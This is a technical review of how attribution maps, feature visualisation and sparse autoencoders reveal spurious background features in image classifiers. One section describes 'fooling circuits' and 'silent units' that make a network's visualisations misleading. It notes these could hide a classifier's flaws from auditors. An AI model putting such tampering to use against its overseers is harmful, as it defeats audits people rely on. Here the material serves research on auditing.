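This reply shows that planted signals leave traces in attribution maps, but its result is of limited use to an auditor. The judge needed maps from 140 networks already labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all had the same fault as those in the test. An auditor with a single network and an unknown fault has no such collection. The maps may also have differed for reasons unrelated to which parts of the image the networks used, since every spurious network was trained on altered pictures.

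### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues returned to the watermark to test whether a map that highlights it reflects what the network learned. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent white logo with text covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and the third version had no logo. For each version, they trained a small CNN with three convolutional layers, repeating the training with five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

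The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a network scores a random picture of a dog as more dog-like than a random picture of the other animal. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
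| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row used the watermark, since their AUROC fell by 13 points when it was no longer associated with dogs. Those in the middle row did almost equally well on every test set. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be prominent in maps from the top row and much less so in maps from the middle row.

To measure this, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. They used five attribution methods, including gradient SHAP (related to integrated gradients) and deconvolution (an older method that passes only positive signals backwards). For comparison, they applied a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network. The ratios below are for cat pictures with the watermark added.

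| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On the same cat pictures without the watermark, the ratios for the five methods were between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore stands out in maps from all three groups of networks, and most for networks trained without it. The edge filter marks it about as strongly as most of the methods do.

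Clark and colleagues used R² to measure how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. When networks trained without watermarks are included, the type of training explains 8% to 31%, but mostly because these networks have the highest ratios, the opposite of what we would expect if a high ratio indicated that a network had learned the watermark.

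The results were similar when the watermark's position varied, but they changed when Clark and colleagues reversed the colour scale so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The reversal doesn't change what a picture shows, and networks trained on the reversed pictures were just as accurate. However, gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark, as did integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks.

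This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, and LRP's first step multiplies each pixel's value by a weight. A bright watermark has high values on the normal scale and low values on the reversed one, so its importance depends on the scale. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark after the reversal, as the edge filter did.

A second experiment used brightness, which has no location in the picture. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, using 15,000 pictures of each, after darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. AUROC was 96.8 on test pictures with the same link and 64.3 when brightness was unrelated to the label, so the networks relied even more on brightness than on the watermark. Four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in brighter pictures,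 regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave brightness extra importance in both dark and light pictures, and only for the confounded networks, as one would want.

### How far the result reaches

The result does not directly apply to Grad-CAM, input gradients or token removal, which were not among the five methods tested. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by pixel values, so it should be less sensitive to the colour scale, although the network's filters may still respond strongly to sharp edges. The experiment used only small CNNs, with no ResNet or transformer. The watermark was only a moderately good clue. A network relying on it alone would have been right 80% of the time, whereas the tag in Adebayo and colleagues' spurious networks determined the answer in at least 85% of cases. Their hand X-rays show a larger difference between spurious and normal networks,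 but their dog photographs don't.

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which discards potentially useful information about whether a region counted for or against the class. Delzer and Bender added watermarks to photographs of faces and made the watermarks bolder on most of the smiling faces. In one picture of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling" and the watermark had negative relevance. Edges alone would not obviously produce this pattern, but confirming that it was learned would require maps from a network trained on watermarks unrelated to smiling.

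Some of the importance assigned to the watermark also seems to reflect a real effect on the networks' answers. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 89.8 on clean pictures, 87.1 when half of each class had a watermark, and 84.7 when the watermark was mostly on dogs. The watermark seems to have pushed their answers towards "cat", although results varied between runs by about as much as the last two scores differ. If so, these networks responded to a feature that training had taught them nothing about. A map could then correctly show that the watermark affected the answer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a link between watermarks and dogs.

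### Suppressors

A network can even have good reason to use a background feature that carries no information about the label. Suppose y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and n is random noise that is unrelated to y. The network receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n.

The best rule is x₁ − x₂, because it equals y exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on x₁, although x₂ alone carries no information about whether the picture shows a dog. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of a dog's ear under a translucent watermark, and x₂ the brightness of the same watermark over a blank wall. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the watermark's effect and leaves the brightness of the ear.

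For a dog with n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. The input gradient gives both inputs an importance of 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them 4 and −3. Both calculations are correct. If x₂ changes and x₁ stays the same, the answer changes, so the rule does use x₂. But someone who took the map as a sign of a spurious correlation and deleted x₂ would leave the rule with only y + n, which is less accurate.

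Clark and colleagues argue that a method should score a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, attribution methods fail on suppressors by design. The standard suits someone looking for spurious correlations but not someone who wants to know what a network responds to, since the suppressor x₂ clearly affects the output. High attribution scores on the background do not show whether the network uses a background feature as evidence for the label or to remove noise from its representation of the object.

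However, suppression probably explains little of the watermark result. Only networks that had seen watermarks in training could have learned to subtract them, so suppression should have given the balanced networks higher ratios than the networks trained without watermarks, but the balanced networks' ratios were lower.

### Comparing maps across a dataset

The difference between confounded and balanced networks was small but consistent. For integrated gradients, the ratios were 1.89 for confounded networks and 1.72 for balanced ones, a difference far too regular to be chance with 1,440 test pictures per split. A single map is therefore weak evidence of what a network learned, but comparing many maps from two networks on the same pictures may still be informative.

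In experiments with planted backgrounds, Barsbey and colleagues found that attribution maps placed less importance on the background when networks were trained at higher learning rates. The brightness of the pictures cannot explain this difference, because the networks saw the same pictures. Le and colleagues, who also used planted backgrounds, found that retraining the last layer barely changed the share of focus on the background. This is weaker evidence, because maps that depend mostly on the picture rather than the network would also barely change.

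*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method built around such comparisons. It uses three networks: the one under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected spurious feature. The main example is CelebA's blond-hair task, with gender as the spurious feature. The training set for the network under test has 4,975 pictures of blond women and 4,975 of men who are not blond, but only 25 in each of the other two groups.

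OSCAR divides each picture into regions and ranks them by their average importance, here computed with Grad-CAM. Taking each region's median rank over all test pictures gives one list of ranks per network. OSCAR then uses linear regression to remove the part of the test and gender networks' lists that the balanced network's list predicts, and correlates the two remainders. A high correlation means that the test network departs from the balanced one by favouring the regions that predict gender. The procedure should also remove much of the problem with bright or sharp-edged regions, because all three networks see the same pictures.

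For ResNet-50s, this partial correlation was 0.96 on the hair task and 0.91 on chest X-rays where the patient's sex was correlated with the disease. As Achara and colleagues added more minority images to the training set, it fell below zero on the hair task and towards zero on the X-rays. Linear probes did not show this change. On the hair task, they decoded gender from the network's activations almost perfectly whether the training data were heavily skewed (an AUROC of 0.98) or balanced (0.97), even though the network trained on skewed data was much less accurate on its worst group.

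Achara and colleagues also intervened in the network just before its last layer, reducing the weight of regions that OSCAR linked to gender and increasing the weight of those linked to hair. Worst-group accuracy on the hair task rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for a ResNet-50 and from 17.2% to 38.0% for another CNN, InceptionV3. When they moved the weights to the wrong places, the ResNet-50 averaged 21.1%. This is much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because it shows that changing those regions changes the network's answers. On the chest X-rays, though, the same intervention raised accuracy by about four points for one network and lowered it slightly for the other.

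OSCAR can only test for a cue that researchers already suspect, because it needs a network trained to predict that cue. It also assumes that each region contains roughly the same thing in every picture. That is reasonable for cropped faces and X-rays, but cows and birds can be anywhere in the frame, so a ranking of fixed regions would mix animal and background.

SpRAy can be used without suspecting a particular spurious feature in advance, and Delzer and Bender tested whether it could sort training pictures into groups by their spurious feature. Most of their deliberately difficult datasets had 800 training pictures, and the smallest groups that went against the usual link between the spurious feature and the class had only 8. They conclude that SpRAy works poorly when the spurious feature is complex or the minority groups are very small. Gender in photographs of faces was one of the difficult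 cases, because it depends on many small details and the maps did not form clear clusters.

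## Feature visualisation as evidence of background features

Feature visualisation searches for a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. Unlike an attribution map, which applies to one photograph, it doesn't need a photograph. If the search for a high "cow" score produces a cow standing in grass, the grass came either from the network's weights or from the search method.

### Activation maximisation step by step

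The experimenter first chooses what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list several options, including one unit at one position, a whole filter map and the score of a class. For classes, they prefer the score to the softmax probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes. The search starts from random noise x, computes how the activation f(x) would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

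x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x.

An input-gradient map uses the same derivative, but feature visualisation recomputes it at every step of the search (2,560 times in *Feature Visualization*) while the weights stay fixed.

Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise. The search finds fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs, much like the pixel changes in adversarial examples. Experimenters therefore add a penalty R(x) for unnatural pictures and look for

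x* = argmax_x [f(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other constraints change how the search builds the picture.

| Constraint | What it contributes | What it may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring at each step | suppresses fine noise | also suppresses real edges and fine texture |
| Small random shifts, rotations and rescalings before each step | removes patterns that work only in one exact position | may hide a real response to exact position |
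| Building the picture from waves (Fourier components) instead of pixels | lets coarse patterns form before fine ones | may under-represent fine detail that the unit responds to |
| An image generator trained on photographs | gives realistic pictures | may add scenery that the generator learned and the classifier did not |

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO, a stricter version of the third constraint, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and lets the search change only the wave's phase (its position). They warn that a visualisation may have to depart from natural images to reveal a spurious feature. Traces of JPEG compression may be one such feature, since a constraint that removes unnatural fine detail could remove them too.

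### Optimised pictures and real photographs

A simpler method is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. This can mislead when features occur together. If a unit responds only to grass, but most of the photographs of grass include cows, the top photographs will show cows on grass, and a person may conclude that the unit detects cows. An optimised picture should show only grass, because adding a cow would not raise the activation. Olah and colleagues therefore argue that optimisation separates the causes of a response from features that merely occur alongside them.

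Photographs can show the variety of inputs that activate a unit, including those that activate it only weakly or moderately, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme example. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and a single picture could easily leave out some of these.

Even a perfectly optimised picture does not show how much each part matters. In the earlier two-number model of a waterbird classifier, the background had a weight of either 1.5 or 0.2. Both versions give their highest score to a waterbird on water, so both would produce a picture with water in it. Only the version with a weight of 1.5 misclassifies a waterbird on land. Water in the picture therefore shows that water raises the score, but not whether the classifier fails without it.

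### Dumbbells, fishing reels and gravel

The best-known example of background in a visualisation comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which shows images of dumbbells produced from a Google image classifier. Every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. The method required the images to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This constraint could hardly have produced the arms, so they probably came from the classifier. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training set might have contained no dumbbells without an arm holding them. They did not report testing the classifier on dumbbells lying on the floor, which would have shown whether it could recognise them without an arm.

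*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) generated several pictures per class. It grouped the training photographs of a class by their activations in a late layer, averaged 15 photographs from each group, and started the search from that average instead of noise. For "fishing reel", this produced reels on ocean blue and forest green, reels beside fish on grass, and people fishing at sea. These pictures are weaker evidence of background features than the dumbbells, because the starting averages already contained the blue or green.

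In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) compared their visualisations with real photographs. For one unit in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16, the optimised picture looked like gravel. The photograph that activated the unit most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit responded to the patches of road but not to the lizard. A unit in the sixth layer responded to the grass and snow around a wolf but not to the wolf. The agreement between the optimised picture, the photograph and the patch responses is good evidence that the transformer encodes these backgrounds, though not that they affect its predictions.

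Backgrounds looked better in the visualisations from transformers than in those from CNNs, so Ghiasi and colleagues tested how well the models use backgrounds by covering either the object or its surroundings in ImageNet photographs. With the object covered, ViT-B/16 had a normalised top-5 accuracy of 31.6%, against 18.7% for a ResNet-50. With the background covered, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. The transformer was better at using backgrounds and also depended on them less, the same combination that Sehwag and colleagues found in stronger networks generally.

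### Training with the backgrounds removed

If the scenery in a visualisation comes from the training images, removing it from those images should remove it from the visualisation. In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) trained four ResNet-18s with the same settings on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes with outlines of the objects. They visualised the networks' features with a simple form of activation maximisation. The accuracies below are for ordinary photographs outside the training set.

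| Training pictures | Accuracy | Visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8% | mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black background | 83.6% | cats' ears and eyes; an orange pot with green leaves |
| Random noise as background | 79.0% | slightly sharper edges, but no recognisable cats |
| Half unaltered, half with black background | 88.8% | cats and plants with some surroundings, such as part of a table |

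The visualisation in the bottom row shows part of a table, which probably came from the unaltered half of the training set, since the network trained only on black backgrounds produced a pot and leaves but no table. But the network in the top row was trained only on unaltered pictures, and its visualisation shows no table either. The absence of scenery from a visualisation is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use scenery.

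Nielsen and colleagues conclude that removing the background makes a network learn features that people can recognise. However, the network trained on noise backgrounds also had no useful scenery, and its pictures were only a little clearer than those of the ordinary network. The clean outline of an object against black may have mattered more than the loss of scenery. The researchers judged the pictures only by eye. They also write that their training methods improved accuracy, but it improved only on the training pictures and fell by 6 to 16 points on other photographs.

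### Networks altered to give false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Their first method, a fooling circuit, connects six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E, really a small CNN of its own, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture from any stage of a visualisation. The other three units compute

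B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F + kE − k), A = B + C,

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100, D is 3 and F is 8. On a photograph, B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, the same as F. During visualisation, B is 3 and C is max(0, 8 − 100) = 0, so A is 3, the same as D. Unit A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but the gradient during a visualisation passes only through D, and the search draws a doughnut.

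Detecting a visualisation is easy because the search that produces it starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Unit E correctly distinguished visualisations from photographs for 99.49% of new pictures. Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a CNN trained on ImageNet, so that visualising one class produced the visualisation of another. They could also replace a visualisation with an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

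Their second method needs no detector. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added a term to each unit's output:

Δy = ReLU(g(x) + b).

Here g is a new filter, and b is so negative that Δy is zero on natural photographs. The added units are called silent units. Visualisation drives activations far beyond the levels that photographs cause, so g eventually outweighs b and the added term determines the resulting image. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

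A company could use such a method to hide a classifier's reliance on backgrounds from an auditor who looks only at visualisations. However, visualising D and F in the fooling circuit still produces the original pictures, and an auditor who knows the trick can look for it. These experiments prove that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such units.

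### Comparing visualisations with photographs in an ordinary network

To find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that visualisations and photographs cause in a standard Inception-V1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two pictures, which is high if the same units are relatively active in both. They then rescaled the average as

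(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff),

where s_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, s_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and s_diff compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that a visualisation of "cat" resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

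The similarity values were close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some similarity is unsurprising in those later layers because the search had maximised the class score. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The visualisations may have scored low because they look unlike the training images. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues used NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Two NINCO photographs of the same class were more alike than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. A moderate difference from the training images is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, although the visualisations may differ from those images much more than the NINCO photographs do.

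This result is more relevant to background features than the deliberate manipulation, because nobody had tampered with the network. It means a visualisation can raise a class score through different activations from those that photographs of the class cause. Green texture in a visualisation of "cow" might therefore reveal little about the effect of real grass. But the evidence covers only one network, ten classes, one visualisation method and units in the last layer. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a visualisation that repeats a cat's eye across the frame may correlate poorly with photographs partly because of its layout.

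A visualisation that passes the check can still mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. If all cows in the training set stand on grass, a unit might respond only to grass while its visualisation shows realistic cows on grass. The visualisation would pass because it activates much the same units as photographs of cows, but it would not reveal that the unit does not respond to the cows.

### What the highest activation says about a unit

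Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better search methods cannot fully solve the problem. At best, a visualisation method finds the pictures that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activation values. Guessing the midpoint of those values for every other picture gives an error of at most half the range. Their theorem is that for neural networks in general, no rule for interpreting the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever the visualisations are, the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some picture for some unit that produces them.

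The proof uses simple functions. Let g be the share of a picture that grass covers. One unit outputs 0 until g reaches 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1 at g = 1. Another rises from 0 to 1 by g = 0.5 and then stays at 1. Both outputs are lowest on a picture without grass and highest on a picture full of grass, so feature visualisation can produce the same two pictures for both units. On a photograph that is half grass, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

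Knowing more about the function rarely helps. The theorem also covers monotonic and piecewise linear functions, and related results rule out reliable prediction for convex functions and linear functions of several inputs. Prediction is always possible for constant functions and linear functions of a single input. If a function can change only slowly, and the user knows how slowly, the visualisations can at least show whether a new picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

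These are worst-case results, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units that mislead in this way. They cite experiments in which people used visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would activate a unit more. The argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, so it is no reason to prefer them to visualisations. However, people in the same experiments did better when they were shown such photographs instead of visualisations.

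Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and always alongside other evidence such as real photographs. The work on gravel, grass and snow in transformers used much the same procedure.

### Visualising vision transformers

Feature visualisation works less well on ViTs than on CNNs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied one procedure to three CNNs and ViT-B/16. The images from all four models showed recognisable colours and textures for classes such as "ladybug", but the transformer's were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries, which makes it harder to tell object from background. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought would activate a unit more. Participants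 found ViT units significantly harder to predict than those of two CNNs. The older Fourier method did not significantly improve predictions compared with no visualisation, but MACO did help.

Whether the pictures are interpretable also depends on which units are visualised. Ghiasi and colleagues got uninterpretable pictures from the keys, queries and values of attention, which have 768 numbers per patch in ViT-B/16. They had more success with the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and expand its vector to 3,072 numbers. They suspect that many features have to share each number in the smaller space.

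Sharing may also explain why *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that different methods produced drastically different pictures of the same unit. Pictures were more coherent for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. In ViTs, such features can respond to just one patch, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches that activate them most instead of whole photographs.

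*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for a picture whose activations match the distribution of activations in real photographs, instead of maximising activation. This gives clearer pictures for large transformers, but it also creates a new way for background to enter. Photographs that activate a unit for birds' beaks often contain grass, so matching all their activations would add grass to the picture even if the unit ignores it. *VITAL* therefore weights each activation by its LRP relevance to the unit. Whether grass appears then depends partly on LRP, which has the weakness that Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

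### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes visualisations clearer without changing the search. Fel and colleagues link the noisy patterns in ordinary visualisations to the network's sensitivity to small pixel changes, which adversarial training reduces. But clearer visualisations can still be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues made the visualisations of units in one layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 look nearly identical, while its accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

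A clearer picture from an adversarially trained network may also show something that an ordinary network never learned. Adversarial training changes the weights, and in Moayeri and colleagues' tests it increased ResNets' relative sensitivity to the background. If an adversarially trained network's picture of "cow" includes a meadow, an ordinary network trained on the same photographs may give the meadow less weight or none. The same caution applies to Salient ImageNet, whose neural features come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

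## Searching trained ImageNet classifiers for background features

The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 activations and computes 1,000 class scores, so checking every unit for every ImageNet class would take about two million judgements. Searches for background features reduce this number by calculating which few units, or combinations of units, contribute most to each class. People then look at pictures that activate each unit or combination and judge whether it responds to the object or to something else.

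This judgement can show that a network encodes the background, but not that the unit's response raises the class score enough to change the predicted class. Published searches differ mainly in how well they test the unit's effect on the score and the prediction.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi searched an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose units are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary network. They averaged each unit's activation over the training images the network assigned to a class, then multiplied the average by the unit's weight for that class. For example, a unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds an average of 1 to the class score. They kept the five units with the largest contributions for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 unit-class pairs.

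Five crowdworkers judged each pair of a class and a unit. They saw the five images that activated the unit most among those the network assigned to the class, heatmaps of where the unit was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it more (activation maximisation that starts from a photograph). They also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled the unit spurious for that class. They labelled 160 pairs in 93 classes as spurious, including all five units for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

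To apply each label to more images, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class, and used the heatmaps to mark the feature in each. Workers then compared the heatmaps for the five images with the highest activations among the 65 and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said that both sets marked the same thing. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images.

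The marked regions can be used to test other networks. If x is the original image, m is the heatmap, with values from 0 to 1, and z is random noise, the altered image is x + σ(z ⊙ m), where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. At σ = 0.25, a person can still recognise everything in the picture, but an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 46 points of accuracy on space bars when the noise covered the neighbouring keys, 42 points on band aids when it covered fingers, and 32 points on plates when it covered food. These drops were measured on the 65 images where the feature is most prominent, not on the whole class.

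For the class "drake" (a male duck), adding noise to spurious regions such as water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points from 95.4%, while adding noise to any one core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This comparison exaggerates the importance of the water, because noise on the head leaves the rest of the duck clear. In a broader test, Singla and Feizi covered either all the marked core regions or all the marked spurious regions at once. Four ordinary CNNs lost similar amounts of accuracy either way, and they interpret this as evidence that the models fail to distinguish core from spurious regions. But the two tests used different images, so similar losses do not necessarily mean that the models rely on both kinds of region equally.

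*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes, with over a million masks. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) chose 15 classes with very strong spurious cues and collected outlines of the objects. Networks relied on spurious features far more in these classes than in RIVAL10. The objects were also smaller and less centred, which the researchers give as a reason. However, *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that across ImageNet, background cues tend to be stronger where objects are smaller and farther from the centre. It is therefore hard to tell whether networks use the background in such pictures because the object is hard to see or because the background is especially informative.

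### Neural PCA

Because Singla and Feizi's ranking uses averages, it can miss a feature that appears in only some images of a class. It can also select several units that respond to the same thing. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues address both problems with neural PCA, which finds combinations of units that vary together within a class.

Let φ(x) be the activations before the last layer and w_k the weights for class k. Multiplying them unit by unit gives ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x), the contribution of each unit to the class score. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds perpendicular directions v_1, v_2, ... along which these contributions vary most across the training images of the class. Component l contributes

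α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

to the score, where ψ̄_k is the class average and ⟨1, v_l⟩ is the sum of the entries of v_l. The class score is exactly the sum of all the α_l plus a constant.

Suppose two units each contribute 4 points to the "hummingbird" score in photographs with a bird feeder and 2 points in photographs without one, and half the photographs have a feeder. The average contributions are (3, 3), which total 6, and the main direction of variation is (1, 1)/√2. The component along this direction adds 2 to the average total when there is a feeder and subtracts 2 when there isn't, giving scores of 8 and 4. Neural PCA therefore combines the two units into one feeder component, whereas a search of single units would list them separately.

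Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and optimised a grey image to raise each one. They kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A labeller marked a component as spurious if its optimised image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest α consistently showed the same thing, and Grad-CAM mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second labeller checked the results, 322 spurious components remained in 230 classes.

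Neuhaus and colleagues report that the Salient ImageNet method found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but under looser criteria than neural PCA. Salient ImageNet also missed features that neural PCA found, namely the feeder for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus for "koala". Neither count therefore gives the true number of spurious features in ImageNet classifiers.

### Spurious ImageNet

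To test whether a flagged feature could trigger the class by itself, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by α and examined the highest-ranked. Four networks, including three with ordinary training, labelled some photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird", even when bees were visible and "bee" was an available label. The photographs are unedited, so they are direct evidence that the background can determine the predicted label.

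The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. Two people confirmed that each photograph lacked the class object. The AUC (also called AUROC, here from 0 to 1) measures how well the network's probability for the class separates these photographs from real test images of the class. A network with a score near 1 can still produce false alarms, because it can label a photograph "hummingbird" when no bird is present, yet give that class a higher probability when the bird is there.

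| Network | Training before the final ImageNet-1k stage | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | none | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

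Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped both architectures, perhaps because that dataset has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. But the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" were still strongly affected.

The transformer's lead over the CNN without this pretraining is weak evidence about architecture. A photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four CNNs, one of them a smaller ConvNeXt, mistook it for the class. The selection therefore favours photographs that CNNs misclassify, much as CounterAnimal favours backgrounds that cause errors in CLIP. It also makes the adversarially trained ResNet-50 look worse, since that network was one of the four and supplied the ranking.

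Neuhaus and colleagues also intervened on the class score with SpuFix, which subtracts max(α_l, 0) for every spurious component, so a feeder can no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". The ResNet-50's AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The components therefore affect which pictures the network scores highest for the class. Some improvement was likely, though, because the test photographs had high values of α. When they transferred the correction to the ConvNeXt-L without extra pretraining, its AUC rose only from 0.803 to 0.819, so the matching directions accounted for little of that network's reliance on spurious features.

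### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can't give more components than there are activations, and real networks may pack more features than that into a layer. A sparse autoencoder allows a longer list. It is a small network trained to reproduce the activations x of another network's layer:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec f + b.

Each entry of f is one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction in the original activations. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|, where the second term keeps most features at zero for any given picture. The TopK variant instead keeps only the k largest features. Training doesn't specify which features the autoencoder should find, so people have to interpret them afterwards.

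In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the 768 activations per patch of a CLIP transformer. To test a feature, they lowered its value, rebuilt the activations, added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error and ran the rest of the network. Lowering a feature for blue feathers changed the prediction from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, lowering a sand feature made a patch-level classifier label sandy patches "earth" or "water" instead.

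The second example shows that the network encodes sand, but because sand was one of the labels, it doesn't show that sand affects how a classifier names an animal. The same method could test this by suppressing sand in photographs of camels, but none of Stevens and colleagues' examples do this.

A feature that is active on background patches may be responding to the object, because attention can carry information about the object into those patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of CLIP features to the patches that caused them, which often differed from the patches where the features were active. Inserting the causal patches into images recovered the activations better than inserting the most active patches.

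Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested autoencoder features on a background. Their classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars using activations from DINOv3, and they took features from an existing autoencoder for CLIP. They changed one feature at a time, used an image generator to draw the corresponding picture, and ran the classifier on it. They counted an edit only if the classifier's answer changed and the new picture's activations showed that the feature had moved in the intended direction.

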